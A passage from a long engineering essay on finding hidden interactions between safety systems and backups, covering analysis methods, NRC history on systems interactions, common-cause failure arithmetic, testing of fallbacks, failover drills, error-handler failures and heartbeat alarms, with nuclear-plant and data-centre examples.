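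Moving the network switch to a circuit that always stays on is easy, but the fire system is harder to change. If the louvres close only when the detector senses heat as well as smoke, engine exhaust will not trip them, but a real fire will have longer to grow. Someone responsible for both the power and the fire protection has to decide whether to make that change.

### Why order multiplies the work

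With 20 automatic actions, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples. At ten minutes each, one analyst would need about 63 hours to review the pairs and 1,140 hours, more than half a working year, to review the triples. These counts leave out sequences that repeat an action, which can matter because the generators at Oyster Creek failed on their second start. With repeats allowed, there are 400 pairs and 8,000 triples.

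Most of these combinations don't need examining. For each action, an analyst can write down what it *changes* and what it *needs*, including power, air, cooling, network connections, stored settings and people. The pair "A, then B" is worth examining only if A changes something that B needs. For triples, two patterns matter most:

- In a chain, A affects B and B affects C.
- In a convergence, A and B both affect C, even if they don't affect each other.

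Suppose each of the 20 actions changes something that three others need, and needs something that three others change. That leaves 60 pairs to examine. There are at most 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 chains and 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 convergences, so at most 300 of the 6,840 ordered triples remain.

The analyst can shorten the list further by removing orders that are physically impossible and orders in which the lost function would return before anyone could need it. Identical redundant trains can share one analysis, as long as someone also examines the case in which they all act at once, as happened at Davis-Besse.

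If nobody knows that the network switch is on the office circuit, that connection will be missing from the lists, and pruning will remove the pair that matters. The lists should therefore come from the drawings and the finished installation, not from the designers' memory. The NRC's *Initial Guidance for the Performance of Systems Interaction Analyses at Selected LWRs* (1982) recommends that specialists from several disciplines walk through the plant together, so that they can judge on the spot whether, for example, a steam leak could reach a junction box across the room. According to the guidance, the less obvious connections are likely to be among the supporting systems, such as instrument power, cooling and lubrication.

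The lists should also describe how an indicator fails. At the Crystal River plant in Florida in February 1980, a fault in a small power supply that was not classed as safety equipment led to the loss of about 150,000 litres of reactor coolant. The fault also left a flow indicator stuck at mid-scale, a plausible reading. An operator balancing the emergency water between the reactor's loops, as his procedure required, did not know the indicator had failed.

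If time is short, automatic actions that have no direction that is always safe deserve attention first. Shutting down a reactor is nearly always the safer choice, but closing an isolation valve may not be. The NRC's *Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-17* (1989), a letter to all US nuclear plants, singles out such actions. Its examples include containment isolation and the logic that isolates a faulty steam generator. Similar logic had already cut off the feedwater at Davis-Besse, and it disabled the isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The letter adds that technicians commonly put part of such logic into its tripped state during a test and assume that this is safe.

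The letter also warns against trusting the word "failsafe". In boiling-water reactors, the control rods can go in only if a certain volume is empty of water. Designers assumed that if the air system serving this volume failed, it would lose all its pressure, which would have been safe. Nobody had analysed a partial loss of pressure, which could let water collect in the volume. This is the same mistake as assuming that a power supply either works normally or fails completely.

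### Four other methods

A matrix helps mainly with pairs. Engineers also use four other methods, which start from different places and so have different blind spots.

In *failure modes and effects analysis*, the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail and traces the effects of each failure. At the data centre, one line would read "smoke detector gives a false signal; louvres close; generator stops". The method is good at finding a single minor part whose failure has distant effects, such as the relay at St. Lucie that ran on outside power. It is poor at finding combinations of failures, because the analyst usually considers one at a time. It is also poorly suited to actions that work correctly and still do harm. Load shedding at the data centre does what its designers intended, so the analyst has no failure to list.

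A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. The analyst chooses an unwanted outcome and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR. Suppose the outcome is that the generator has stopped *and* the monitoring is dead. Either can fail for reasons of its own, *g* for the generator and *m* for the monitoring, or because of a shared event *s*, such as the loss of a small power supply that feeds both. Then

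(*g* OR *s*) AND (*m* OR *s*) = (*g* AND *m*) OR *s*

The event *s* is enough by itself, although the design seems to require two separate failures. If *g* and *m* are independent and each has a 2% chance of occurring, the chance of both is 0.04%. An *s* with a 0.1% chance adds 2.5 times as much risk as both occurring together.

Fault trees are therefore good at exposing shared causes, provided the analyst follows both branches down to where they meet. If the tree stops at "monitoring fails", *s* never appears. An ordinary fault tree also ignores order. It treats "load shedding, then fire alarm" and "fire alarm, then load shedding" as the same combination, although only one leaves the engineer asleep. Some extended fault trees can represent order, but they are harder to build and calculate. A fault tree covers only the outcomes that someone thought to put at the top.

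*Sneak circuit analysis* looks for problems that can occur in a circuit when no part has failed. The standard example is the launch of Mercury-Redstone 1 on 21 November 1960, an uncrewed test of the rocket that was to carry the first American into space. The engine fired and the rocket rose about ten centimetres. Then the engine shut down, and the rocket settled back on the pad, upright and full of fuel.

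Two cables connected the rocket's tail to the ground equipment. The control cable was supposed to come out before the power cable, which also provided the electrical ground. That day the power cable came out a few hundredths of a second before the control cable. Without its normal return path, the current flowed through the relay for a normal engine shutdown.

The shutdown signal was also the capsule's cue that the engine had finished its work, so the capsule jettisoned its escape tower, a small rocket that would pull it clear in an emergency. The tower flew away without the capsule, which then released its parachutes on the pad. An astronaut on board would have been sitting on a fuelled rocket with no means of escape. A parachute hung down the side where the wind could catch it, and engineers waited until the next morning for the batteries to run down before they approached. NASA later added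 a ground strap that would stay connected longer than either cable, and blocked the shutdown signal from reaching the capsule until about two minutes into the flight.

Boeing developed sneak circuit analysis for NASA later in the 1960s. Analysts redraw the circuit as simple patterns and compare each with a list of known trouble spots. One pattern is an H, in which current can flow either way along a crossbar joining two separate circuits. The analysts look for unintended paths, unintended timing, misleading indications and misleading labels. At the data centre, the breaker marked "office" would count as a misleading label because it also feeds the alarms. The method depends on accurate drawings of the circuit as built. It does not follow effects that travel through air, water or people, so it would miss the exhaust smoke.

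*STPA*, or system-theoretic process analysis, is the newest of the four. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for systems in which software and people make many of the decisions. The analyst draws who or what controls each part and what information comes back, then considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For load shedding at the data centre, they are:

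- The action doesn't happen when it should, and the generator is overloaded.
- The action happens when it does harm, because the alarms depend on the office circuit.
- The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, such as before a fire alarm has gone out.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long, so that the alarms stay off after the need has passed.

The analyst then works out how each could happen. STPA suits hidden interactions well, since it treats a correct action in the wrong circumstances as a hazard and includes the monitoring path from the start. But an analyst might easily leave out smoke drifting across a room, because it is not a control action. The method also gives no probabilities, so someone else has to decide which scenarios on a long list are worth spending money on.

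| Method | Starts from | Best at finding | Tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction matrix | Pairs of systems | Effects between systems that different people designed | Combinations of three or more |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | Each part | Single failures with distant effects | Harm from equipment that works correctly |
| Fault tree | One unwanted outcome | Causes shared by several protections | Order, and outcomes nobody chose |
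| Sneak circuit analysis | The circuit as built | Unintended paths and timing | Effects outside the circuit |
| STPA | Control actions and feedback | Correct actions in the wrong circumstances | Physical proximity; it gives no likelihoods |

Regulators took some time to adapt to this kind of analysis. In a draft report on digital safety systems, the NRC (2014) acknowledged that it had no explicit guidance for reviewing a hazard analysis. The draft focused on hazards caused by inadequate engineering.

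### Several searches of the same plant

The NRC tried several of these methods in the 1980s. Sandia Laboratories first applied fault trees to one reactor design, under a plan that allowed 24 months and $560,000. Sandia looked for combinations of failures that could defeat a safety function, then added six supporting systems to see which combinations shrank, as when *s* replaces *g* and *m* above. According to the NRC's 1982 guidance, Sandia found a few potentially harmful interactions. Only one, between a relief valve and the valve that backs it up, needed immediate correction, and the investigation of the Three Mile Island accident had already found it.

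The NRC then had three other laboratories survey the available methods. The laboratories concluded that no method was adequate alone and recommended combining them, with a logic model to choose which systems to examine and then a detailed search that included visual inspection of the plant. They also drew attention to digraph-matrix analysis, in which an arrow runs from each part to everything it directly affects. A computer can then follow the arrows and list everything a failure can reach. To compare this method with fault trees, the NRC had it tried on a high-pressure injection system that fault trees had already covered.

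The fullest comparison was at Indian Point 3 in New York, where three teams each searched the plant. Ebasco Services' *Indian Point No. 3 Nuclear Power Plant Systems Interaction Study*, commissioned by the plant's owner, used matrix sheets and photographs, and covered physically connected and unconnected systems separately. *Fault Tree Application to the Study of Systems Interactions at Indian Point* (Youngblood, Hanan and colleagues, 1986) used fault trees, and *Digraph Matrix Analysis for Systems Interactions at Indian Point Unit 3* (Alesso, Altenbach and colleagues, 1986) used the arrow method.

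The fault-tree team found a single failure that could disable the plant's low-pressure emergency injection. Nobody had detected it in about ten years of operation, despite ordinary reviews and tests. The owner changed the switching logic of a safety bus and some procedures. This is probably the best evidence from the period that a deliberate search can find something important, though it is only one finding from one plant.

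### The dispute over completeness

The NRC closed its programme on systems interactions, which it called Unresolved Safety Issue A-17, in September 1989. It announced this in the letter mentioned above, also known as Generic Letter 89-18. The agency's summary in *Item A-17* records that the issue was resolved with no new or revised requirements for the plants. The staff had several reasons for not recommending further broad searches:

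- Broad searches had not proved worth their cost. In 1982 the staff had estimated $2 million for one plant, and about 18 months for the analysis and its review.
- A full search gave no great assurance of finding all the harmful interactions, or even most of them.
- The interactions are subtle and differ from plant to plant, so eliminating them all is impossible.
- The subject is unmanageable unless someone limits it, since almost any serious event can be described as an interaction between systems.
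- Other work already covered the most worrying kinds. Plants had to examine themselves for severe-accident weaknesses, including internal flooding, and separate programmes dealt with earthquakes and electrical power.

The staff expected the continuing review of incidents to catch much of the rest. An internal NRC review committee supported the decision.

The case against it begins with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the independent experts who had first raised the issue. In a July 1983 letter, the committee said it was "perplexed and even disturbed" that the staff still seemed to be deciding whether the problem was significant (ACRS, 1983). It wanted the general study to end and each plant's owner to begin a systematic search, under broad criteria instead of detailed rules. The committee was objecting to years of delay and could not have been answering the reasons the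 staff gave six years later.

Those reasons have weaknesses. A search may miss something, so it shouldn't be called complete, but that is a weak reason not to search. Testing can also miss things, as can the incident reviews that the staff preferred. Judging whether a search is worth its cost also requires an estimate of how many dangerous interactions remain, which nobody knows. And incident reviews work best for flaws that many plants share, whereas the NRC stressed in its own letter that harmful interactions depend on the details of each plant.

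The letter acknowledges that harmful interactions "will probably continue to happen" and that a properly focused search for certain types should improve safety at existing plants. It asks plant owners to keep such interactions in mind when they do other safety studies, but does not require them to search. A later programme covered some of the topics that A-17 left out. The summary of that programme in the NRC's *Issue 172* lists subjects for plant examinations, including the effects of fire suppression on safety equipment and of earthquakes that set off the sprinklers.

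The staff's position still has some merit. Two million dollars at each of a hundred plants would have come to $200 million, which owners could have spent on weaknesses they already knew about. Sandia's only urgent finding was already known. The argument is much weaker for a plant that hasn't been built, where fixing a problem may only mean redrawing a pipe. The NRC seems to have agreed, because the AP600 evaluation grew out of talks with its staff only a few years after the closure.

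Nobody can prove that a search was complete, but two separate searches of the same design give a rough estimate of how many interactions both missed. Suppose one team finds 10 interactions, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the interactions, there are about 20 in total. The two teams together found 14, so about 6 remain. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

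The estimate also assumes that the teams work independently. If both use the same outdated drawing, they will miss the same connections and their lists will overlap heavily, so the estimate of what is left to find will be far too low.

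## Testing fallbacks and monitors, and what a clean record proves

A test runs the equipment as it actually is, so a wrong drawing can't distort the results the way it can distort a search on paper. But a test covers only the conditions that somebody set up. People can easily read too much into a long record of passes, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

### How much a backup is worth

Take an invented plant whose normal cooling fails 0.1 times a year and whose backup is unavailable 1% of the time. If the two are independent, the plant loses both 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that 5% of the failures of the normal cooling also disable the backup. The rate becomes

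0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.00595 a year

That is once in about 170 years, or six times as often. Nearly all of it comes from the 5%. A backup ten times as reliable would cut the rate by only about 14%, while halving the 5% would cut it by about 42%.

The same arithmetic applies to common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 US reactor safety study. The simplest model uses a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables the other. If each of two identical pumps has a 1% chance of failing when needed and beta is 5%, the chance that both fail is about 0.06%, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

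Beta factors come from maintenance records. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) supplies them for the Norwegian petroleum industry, with checklists for particular kinds of equipment. Researchers there reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six facilities and got higher values than many data sources give.

An average like this can hide the interactions that a search is meant to find. Suppose one of 20 plants has a flaw that always disables the backup, and the other 19 have none. The average share is 5% and the average rate is the same 0.00595 a year, but no plant has that rate. Nineteen of them lose both systems once in 1,000 years, and the plant with the flaw loses both once in ten years.

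Two copies of the same program are an extreme case, because they share every design mistake. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), the NRC accepts three ways of addressing shared mistakes in a plant's most important digital systems: different designs within the system, extensive testing, or another method it approves. Amazon runs separate copies of its basic services in each data-centre zone and avoids changing several zones at once, so that a bad update should reach only one zone.

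### How often to test

A backup on standby can break without anyone noticing. If faults arise at a rate of λ a year and a test every *T* years reveals them, a fault lasts half an interval on average before someone finds it. The backup is therefore broken for about λ*T*/2 of the time. Tests have a cost too, since many backups are out of service while staff test them. For an invented backup that develops a fault once in ten years and is unavailable for four hours during each test:

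| Test every | Unavailable from unnoticed faults | Unavailable during tests | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week | 0.1% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Month | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Year | 5% | 0.05% | 5% |

The best interval in this example is about five weeks. Testing every week would more than double the time without a backup.

The formula works for faults that develop over time and that the test can reveal. A hidden interaction is often in the design from the first day, and running the wrong test more often will not find it. That may be one reason routine tests revealed so few of the interactions in the survey by Murphy and colleagues.

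### What thirty successes prove

Suppose a backup generator has passed 30 independent tests in a row, each resembling a real demand. If its true chance of failure were 10%, the probability of passing all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence can therefore rule out a failure chance of 10%, but not one below 9.5%. After *n* tests without a failure, this limit is approximately 3/*n*. Showing that the chance is below 1% takes 299 successes in a row, or almost 25 years of monthly tests.

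The 10% is an upper bound, and the true figure may well be much lower. Records from other generators can justify a lower estimate if those generators really are similar.

The assumption about realistic conditions matters more. Suppose one real demand in five comes soon after a start and stop, as one did at Oyster Creek, but every test starts the engine from standby. The 30 passes give no information about that fifth. In the worst case, the generator fails on all of those demands and on 10% of the rest, for an overall failure rate of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

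A test may also cover less of a circuit than its title suggests. The NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996) describes what Detroit Edison found in 1994 when it reviewed the test procedures at its Fermi 2 plant in Michigan. For the pumps that remove decay heat, the company had separate procedures for the electrical and instrument sides of the starting circuit, and neither covered the wires between them. No procedure checked that the breaker would stay open while the voltage on its bus was too low. Several different signals could start a diesel generator, but the tests did not try them one at a time. If two signals arrive together and the engine starts, the test shows only that at least one of them works.

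The NRC had warned plants about such gaps in five earlier notices. This time it asked every plant to compare its circuit drawings, including parallel paths, interlocks, bypasses and inhibits, with its test procedures line by line. It thought the untested parts were probably very small, and it knew of no case in which such a gap had left a safety system unavailable during an event. That is mildly reassuring, but safety systems are rarely needed in real events, so an untested wire could stay broken for a long time before it left a system unavailable during one.

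### Integrated tests

An integrated test creates several conditions together. At a nuclear plant, the usual one combines a loss of outside power with the safety injection signal that would follow a broken coolant pipe. Staff normally do this during a refuelling shutdown, by disconnecting a safety bus from the grid and sending the signal. The diesel generator must then start, the bus must drop its loads, and the sequencer must reconnect the pumps in order. This tests the real relays at full speed, along with the connections that separate tests leave out.

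In 1980, testing at San Onofre 1 in California found an important flaw, according to the NRC's *Issue 26*. After a pipe break, the plant's procedure called for operators to block the safety injection signal once it had taken effect. If outside power then failed, the sequencer would not automatically reconnect the safety pumps. The test found the flaw only because it included a step from the written procedure. According to *Issue 17*, the NRC had already been working on the problem sporadically since late 1976.

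The standard combination of a pipe break and a power loss has a weakness, because it makes the two events simultaneous. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-17* (1993) warned that the control logic at some plants might respond correctly to either event alone or to both at once, but not to one followed by the other. A delay is quite plausible, because when a reactor shuts down, the grid loses a large power station, and the disturbance can cut off the plant's outside supply some seconds later.

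The warning followed a discovery at the Surry plant in Virginia, which Martinez-Guridi, Samanta and colleagues, in *Evaluation of LOCA With Delayed Loop and Loop With Delayed LOCA*, explain:

1. A pipe breaks. Outside power is still available, and the safety pumps start on it.
2. Half a minute or more later, outside power fails.
3. The logic has no command to disconnect the pumps that are already running, because no pump would be running yet if both events had happened together.
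4. The diesel has to start all the pumps in one go, and it may trip or suffer damage.

If the power fails within the first few seconds, the pumps have not started and there is no problem, so a test that sends both signals at the same moment would pass every time.

In plants that do disconnect the pumps, the breakers can close, open and close again in quick succession, and the protection against repeated closing can then lock them out, much as at Brunswick. Redundant trains usually connect their pumps on the same timetable, so the breakers in all of them can lock out at once. Martinez-Guridi and colleagues thought an operator was unlikely to know how to clear the lockout.

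It is less clear how much the delayed power loss matters. The NRC's first estimate for Surry ranged from 8 core-damage accidents per million years of operation to 2,400, depending on whether outside power fails after 0.1% of pipe breaks or after 30%. The NRC gave the issue high priority in 1995. *Issue 171* records that later studies put the risk far lower than expected, and that the agency closed the issue without new requirements. Yet Martinez-Guridi and colleagues, whose study it cites, conclude that such an accident can dominate a plant's risk, and that the risk varies about a hundredfold with the design. The two positions are probably compatible, because the first estimate treated every plant as having the worst design, although the NRC guessed that no more than 10% to 20% did. The NRC's conclusion is about the plants as a group, so somebody responsible for one plant still has to find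 out which design it has.

The obvious improvement is to vary the delay between the two signals. Every run on the plant wears large motors and engines, so it makes sense to try dozens of delays on a simulator or on the logic alone, and then two or three on the equipment. Integrated tests are also risky, because a safety bus loses power if its diesel fails the test. Staff therefore tend to test one train at a time, with the reactor cold. That is prudent, but the test then can't show what happens when every train acts at once or when a valve has to open against full pressure, both of which mattered at Davis-Besse.

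### Failover drills

In a failover drill, staff move real work from the normal system to its backup. Unlike most tests, this puts the full load on the backup, with its actual users and operators. The main risk is that the drill causes an outage. If the backup fails during the drill, there may be no other system ready to take over.

Drills tend to mislead because the handover is too orderly, with a healthy normal system passing on good data. FirstEnergy's alarm servers would probably have passed a drill on an ordinary day, because the standby would not have inherited a stalled program. A drill is more realistic if it cuts the normal system's power or network without first signaling a handover, or feeds the standby a copy of corrupted data.

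Short drills can also miss faults. The *Dali*'s generator 3 would still have passed a four-minute drill with its fuel pump off. A drill has to last longer than any reserve that could be keeping the backup going, such as fuel left in a line, battery charge, or stored copies of data that expire after an hour. It should also switch back to the normal system and then fail over again, because a state left over from the first failover may block the second.

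A drill can reveal only the problems that arise from what its planners choose to switch off. Facebook's drills, for example, had never covered the loss of the network that joined its data centres.

### Fault injection

In software, testers can create failures directly, a method called fault injection. They stop a process, drop network messages or make a function return an error, then watch how the rest of the system responds. Doing this in the live service tests the system with its real configuration and traffic, which a test copy never quite matches. It can also hurt customers, so engineers normally start with a small share of requests and keep a way to stop the experiment that doesn't depend on the system under test.

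Injecting a fault reproduces an error but may not reproduce the conditions that would cause it. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Jacob Gabrielson, gives the example of a program that falls back to slower storage when a request for memory fails. A tester can intercept the request and return an error, and the fallback will run and pass the test. But on a real machine, the request fails when there is almost no memory left. The fallback would then have to run with that shortage, perhaps while other programs were competing for the same slow storage.

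Limiting an experiment to a small share of requests can also hide problems, because a fallback that puts extra load on a shared resource looks harmless when only 1% of the traffic uses it.

### Error handlers that nobody had run

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) has the best figures on how software fallbacks fail. It covers a random sample of 198 of the 17,216 failures reported in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. At least two people examined each sampled failure. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or data.

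In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal, and then handled it wrongly. Among the other failures in the sample, the share with faulty error handling was only 25%. The catastrophic cases break down as follows:

| What was wrong | Share of the 48 |
| --- | --- |
| The handler ignored the error, or only wrote it to a log | 25% |
| The handler shut everything down in response to too broad a class of errors | 8% |
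| The handler contained a note such as "TODO" where the code should have been | 2% |
| The handler contained another mistake that running it once would expose | 23% |
| The handler contained a subtler mistake | 34% |
| The error handling was not at fault | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 58%, which is the basis for the paper's title. In those cases, a short test or even a careful reading of the handler would have been enough to catch the fault.

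One of the HDFS failures is a simple example of a hidden interaction. Each storage server registers with a central server when it starts, and it is supposed to shut down if the two run incompatible software versions. The programmers had written the code to shut it down after *any* error during registration, so a brief glitch in the central server brought down every storage server in the cluster.

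Yuan and colleagues recommend working backwards from the error handler, because random fault injection may never cause a fault at the right moment. One HBase failure required a server to open a piece of a table and then die, and a second server to open the same piece before the central server finished recording the first opening. The handler for the resulting error shut down the whole cluster. A tester who starts from the handler can look for an input that triggers that error, or force the error directly. The team also wrote a program that searches code for the crudest mistakes in error handlers. Developers of the nine systems it was run on fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it reported.

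The sample comes from bug reports that developers had confirmed, and an error that a handler deals with correctly leaves no report. So the 92% is a share of catastrophes and doesn't measure how often error handlers fail. HBase alone accounts for 21 of the 48 cases. The paper's margin of error of about 7 percentage points applies to the full sample. For a figure such as 58% of the 48 cases, it is closer to 14 points.

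Across the whole sample, 77% of the failures needed more than one event, and the order mattered in 88% of those, but 98% of all the failures could occur on three machines or fewer. A small test rig is therefore usually enough if the events come in the right order. Only one failure needed a very large number of connections or machines. Overloads may be underrepresented, though, because a company whose own traffic overwhelms its database has little reason to report that as a bug in someone else's software.

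### The case for having no fallback

Gabrielson goes further and argues that, because fallbacks are hard to test, a service should almost never have one. He says Amazon mostly avoids them. By "fallback" he means only a different mechanism that produces the same result. He does not object to failover, which is switching to another copy of the same service.

His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show an up-to-date shipping speed for each product. The supply-chain database that held this information could not handle the website's traffic, so each web server cached recent results. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and the database locked up because every web server queried it at once. Every page on the site stopped loading because the web servers were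 waiting for the database, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide came to a halt because they used the same database. Without the fallback, the site would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

Stopping one cache in a test would not have revealed this problem. If there were 1,000 web servers, the one without its cache would send the database only a thousandth of the load that all of them sent together.

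The general argument against fallbacks is that a fallback must be worse than the normal path in some way, or the service would use it all the time. It starts running when something is already wrong, and then adds load or delay. Because it rarely runs, its bugs can go unnoticed for years, until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. On this view, engineers would do better to spend the effort on the main path.

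Amazon prefers several alternatives. The program that made a failed request can retry it. A service can send out data before anyone needs it. For example, Amazon's virtual servers receive their login credentials in advance, and these stay valid for hours if the delivery system breaks down. A service can also run both paths all the time and choose between their answers at random, so that a fault in either appears during normal operation. Retries also need monitoring, because a service that has rarely retried may suddenly make thousands of attempts.

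The article describes one outage in detail and otherwise relies on the company's experience. It does not count the fallbacks that worked and were therefore forgotten. It also advises strengthening the main path, for example by using a more dependable database such as DynamoDB instead of a fallback between two data stores. Such a database may well fail less often, but when DynamoDB failed in October 2025, many services failed with it.

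Some functions can't go without a fallback. A web page can leave out the shipping speed, but a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat when the grid fails. US rules therefore require a plant's own power supply to keep the core cooled after a loss of outside power. The NRC also requires periodic tests of that supply, and each plant must be able to withstand a loss of all alternating current for a time. Such equipment can seldom be run continuously, and connecting a diesel generator to the grid early can be counterproductive, as it was at Fort St. Vrain.

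The two cases differ in how the harm of doing without the function compares with the harm a bad fallback can add. Suppose that a missing shipping speed does 1 unit of harm and a total outage does 1,000. A fallback that works 99.8% of the time and causes a total outage the other 0.2% prevents about 1 unit of harm per use but adds 2 on average, so it isn't worth having even though it nearly always works. At a reactor with no other cooling, the worst outcome is already on its way, so even a poor fallback is likely to be worth using. Gabrielson allows for essential fallbacks, and wants them to run in production as often as possible.

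### Heartbeat alarms

A heartbeat alarm sounds when a regular signal from the monitored system stops. It is meant to show whether a lack of other alarms means that the plant is running normally or that the monitor has failed.

The timing of the alarm is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting failures quickly. Suppose a system sends one signal a minute, and the network loses 1% of them at random. An alarm after every missed signal would sound about 14 times a day, and people would soon ignore it. If the alarm sounds only after three misses in a row, a false alarm comes about once every two years, but a real failure goes unnoticed for about three minutes. Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so false alarms will be more frequent than that.

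To avoid a gray failure, sending a test alarm along the whole monitoring path is safer than relying on a program's own report that it is running. This heartbeat should share as much as possible with the real alarms, so that it fails when they would.

The watcher that receives the signal should share as little as possible with the system it watches. If both depend on the same power supply, network or name lookup, one failure silences both. In the hypothetical data centre where load shedding cut off the network switch, a watcher inside the building would have detected the missing signal but been unable to send an alert. A watcher at another site could have called the engineer within minutes, and she would have arrived before the battery ran out. The call has to reach her by a route that doesn't pass through the building.

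The watcher can fail as well. Two watchers at different sites can check each other, but a person still has to notice when an expected message doesn't arrive. People are bad at this unless checking for it is an item on a checklist they fill in every day.

A heartbeat detects only the loss of a signal, so it can miss data that keep arriving but are wrong. *Hidden Safety Systems Failures and their Contribution to Catastrophic Events* (English, Yunusa-Kaltungo and Palcic, 2025) describes such a case. On 9 September 2010, workers were replacing an uninterruptible power supply at a gas terminal in Milpitas, California, when two redundant 24-volt supplies began to deliver erratic voltages. The pressure transmitters sent a false low reading, and the regulating valves opened fully. The erratic voltages also disturbed the valve position sensors, so the control centre received false signals too. The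 pressure rose, and a pipe with a defective weld from 1956 burst under a residential street in San Bruno, killing eight people. The weld was the main cause, but the fault in the power supplies had disrupted both the control of the pressure and the monitoring of the valves.

An independent pressure gauge with its own power supply could have shown the contradiction. Finding out whether such a check works takes a sabotage test, in which someone deliberately creates the fault to see who notices. The guards around AI agents need to be tested the same way. The test has to create the right fault, though. Testers might have learned little about the effects of an erratic voltage by simply switching off the power supplies at Milpitas.

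## Writing procedures around automatic actions

Designers can't remove every interaction they know about. The repair may cost too much, or the automatic action may work only if it temporarily takes some control away from the operators. The operators then depend on a written procedure that lists what they have lost and how to get it back. In the emergency procedures for Westinghouse's pressurised-water reactors, for example, one routine step turns off the automatic restart of emergency cooling.

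### What the safety injection reset removes

Safety injection starts when instruments detect signs of a serious leak, such as low pressure in the reactor or high pressure in the containment. The safety injection signal shuts down the reactor, starts the pumps that force water into it, starts the auxiliary feedwater and closes most of the pipes through the containment wall. It also starts the diesel generators, which run without load unless outside power fails.

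The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, explains that a memory relay keeps sending the signal after the original cause has cleared. Operators can't cancel it for about 60 seconds. The delay keeps them from interrupting a genuine start, and it gives valves and pumps time to finish a sequence that would leave some systems misaligned if stopped halfway.

The operators eventually have to cancel the signal because they can't stop the pumps while it is present. If the high-pressure pumps run too long, they can fill the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and force open its relief valve. If the valve then sticks open, coolant leaks out through it.

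Pressing the reset button removes the start command, but the pumps keep running until someone turns them off. The reset also blocks all further automatic safety injection. Without this block, a low-pressure signal that was still present would trigger it again as soon as the operator released the button. The block ends when an operator starts safety injection by hand, or when someone closes the reactor trip breakers, the switches that supply power to the control rod drives. These breakers stay open after a shutdown, so automatic safety injection normally stays blocked for the rest of the accident.

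Losing outside power after the reset causes a further problem, which testing had exposed at San Onofre 1. Westinghouse's guideline *SI Termination Following Excessive RCS Cooldown* (1982) explains that the control logic then connects the normal blackout loads to the diesels but leaves out the emergency pumps. According to the NRC, at some plants the logic would connect no loads, or might fail to restart the diesels' own cooling.

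The 1982 guideline has two cautions above the reset step. One is that safety injection will not restart automatically until someone resets the reactor trip breakers. The other is that after a loss of outside power, "manual action may be required to restart safeguards equipment".

### The same accident with and without the caution

Suppose a pipe has a small leak that the containment's instruments have not yet detected:

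1. Reactor pressure falls and safety injection starts. Outside power is available, so the diesels idle.
2. The operators check the automatic actions and leave the high-pressure pumps running, because the reactor still needs the water.
3. They reset the signal so that they can restore compressed air to the containment and stop the low-pressure pumps.
4. Outside power fails, and the remaining injection pumps stop.
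5. The diesels connect and pick up the loads for an ordinary blackout. The injection pumps stay off.

Step 3 follows Westinghouse's *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1983), though it may look careless. A crew can reach the reset at step 33 even after finding at step 26 that it must not stop the injection pumps, so the reset doesn't mean that the danger is over.

A crew that has not read the caution could reasonably expect the pumps to start automatically again, having just watched them do so. The diesels are running and the safety buses have power. The flow meters for the injection pumps read zero, but the crew is dealing with a blackout and may not look at them until the reactor's pressure or water level falls.

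A crew that remembers the caution checks the injection pumps as soon as the diesels have connected, and starts them by hand. The 1982 guideline also has a foldout page that stays open beside the main text. Under its instructions, a crew that has stopped injection must restart it if reactor pressure drops by 200 pounds per square inch (about 1.4 megapascals), the water comes too close to boiling, or the level in the pressuriser falls by 10%.

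### Generic Issue 17 and what came after it

The NRC assessed this hazard as Generic Issue 17. Its estimate multiplied three numbers:

- A pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation.
- Outside power fails by chance in the following hour with a probability of 0.002%.
- In 10% of cases, the operators reset the signal improperly and the diesels do not supply the emergency pumps.

The product is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or once in 500 million years of operation. The NRC estimated that retraining and new procedures would cost $660,000 per plant over 30 years. For the 43 plants concerned, that is about $5.5 million for each person-rem (a unit of the total radiation dose to a population) avoided. The agency dropped the issue. It noted that the guidelines from all three makers of pressurised-water reactors already covered restoring the emergency loads, and it expected every plant to have procedures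 based on them by mid-1984.

The result depends much more on the 0.002% figure than on the assumed 10% operator error rate. If the operators always failed, the result would still be only 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The 0.002% is valid only if the power loss is unrelated to the accident.

But an accident can itself cause a loss of outside power, as the NRC warned plants in 1993 after the discovery at Surry. An industry group objected that the resolution of Issue 17 had settled the matter, and the NRC replied that Issue 17 had covered a different scenario. The NRC's revised warning, *Safety Systems Response to Loss of Coolant and Loss of Offsite Power* (1994), states that the sequence in Issue 17 is not a concern, but that faster power losses caused by the accident are. Issue 171 covered those faster losses, which occur before the reset, so it didn't reopen the reset hazard.

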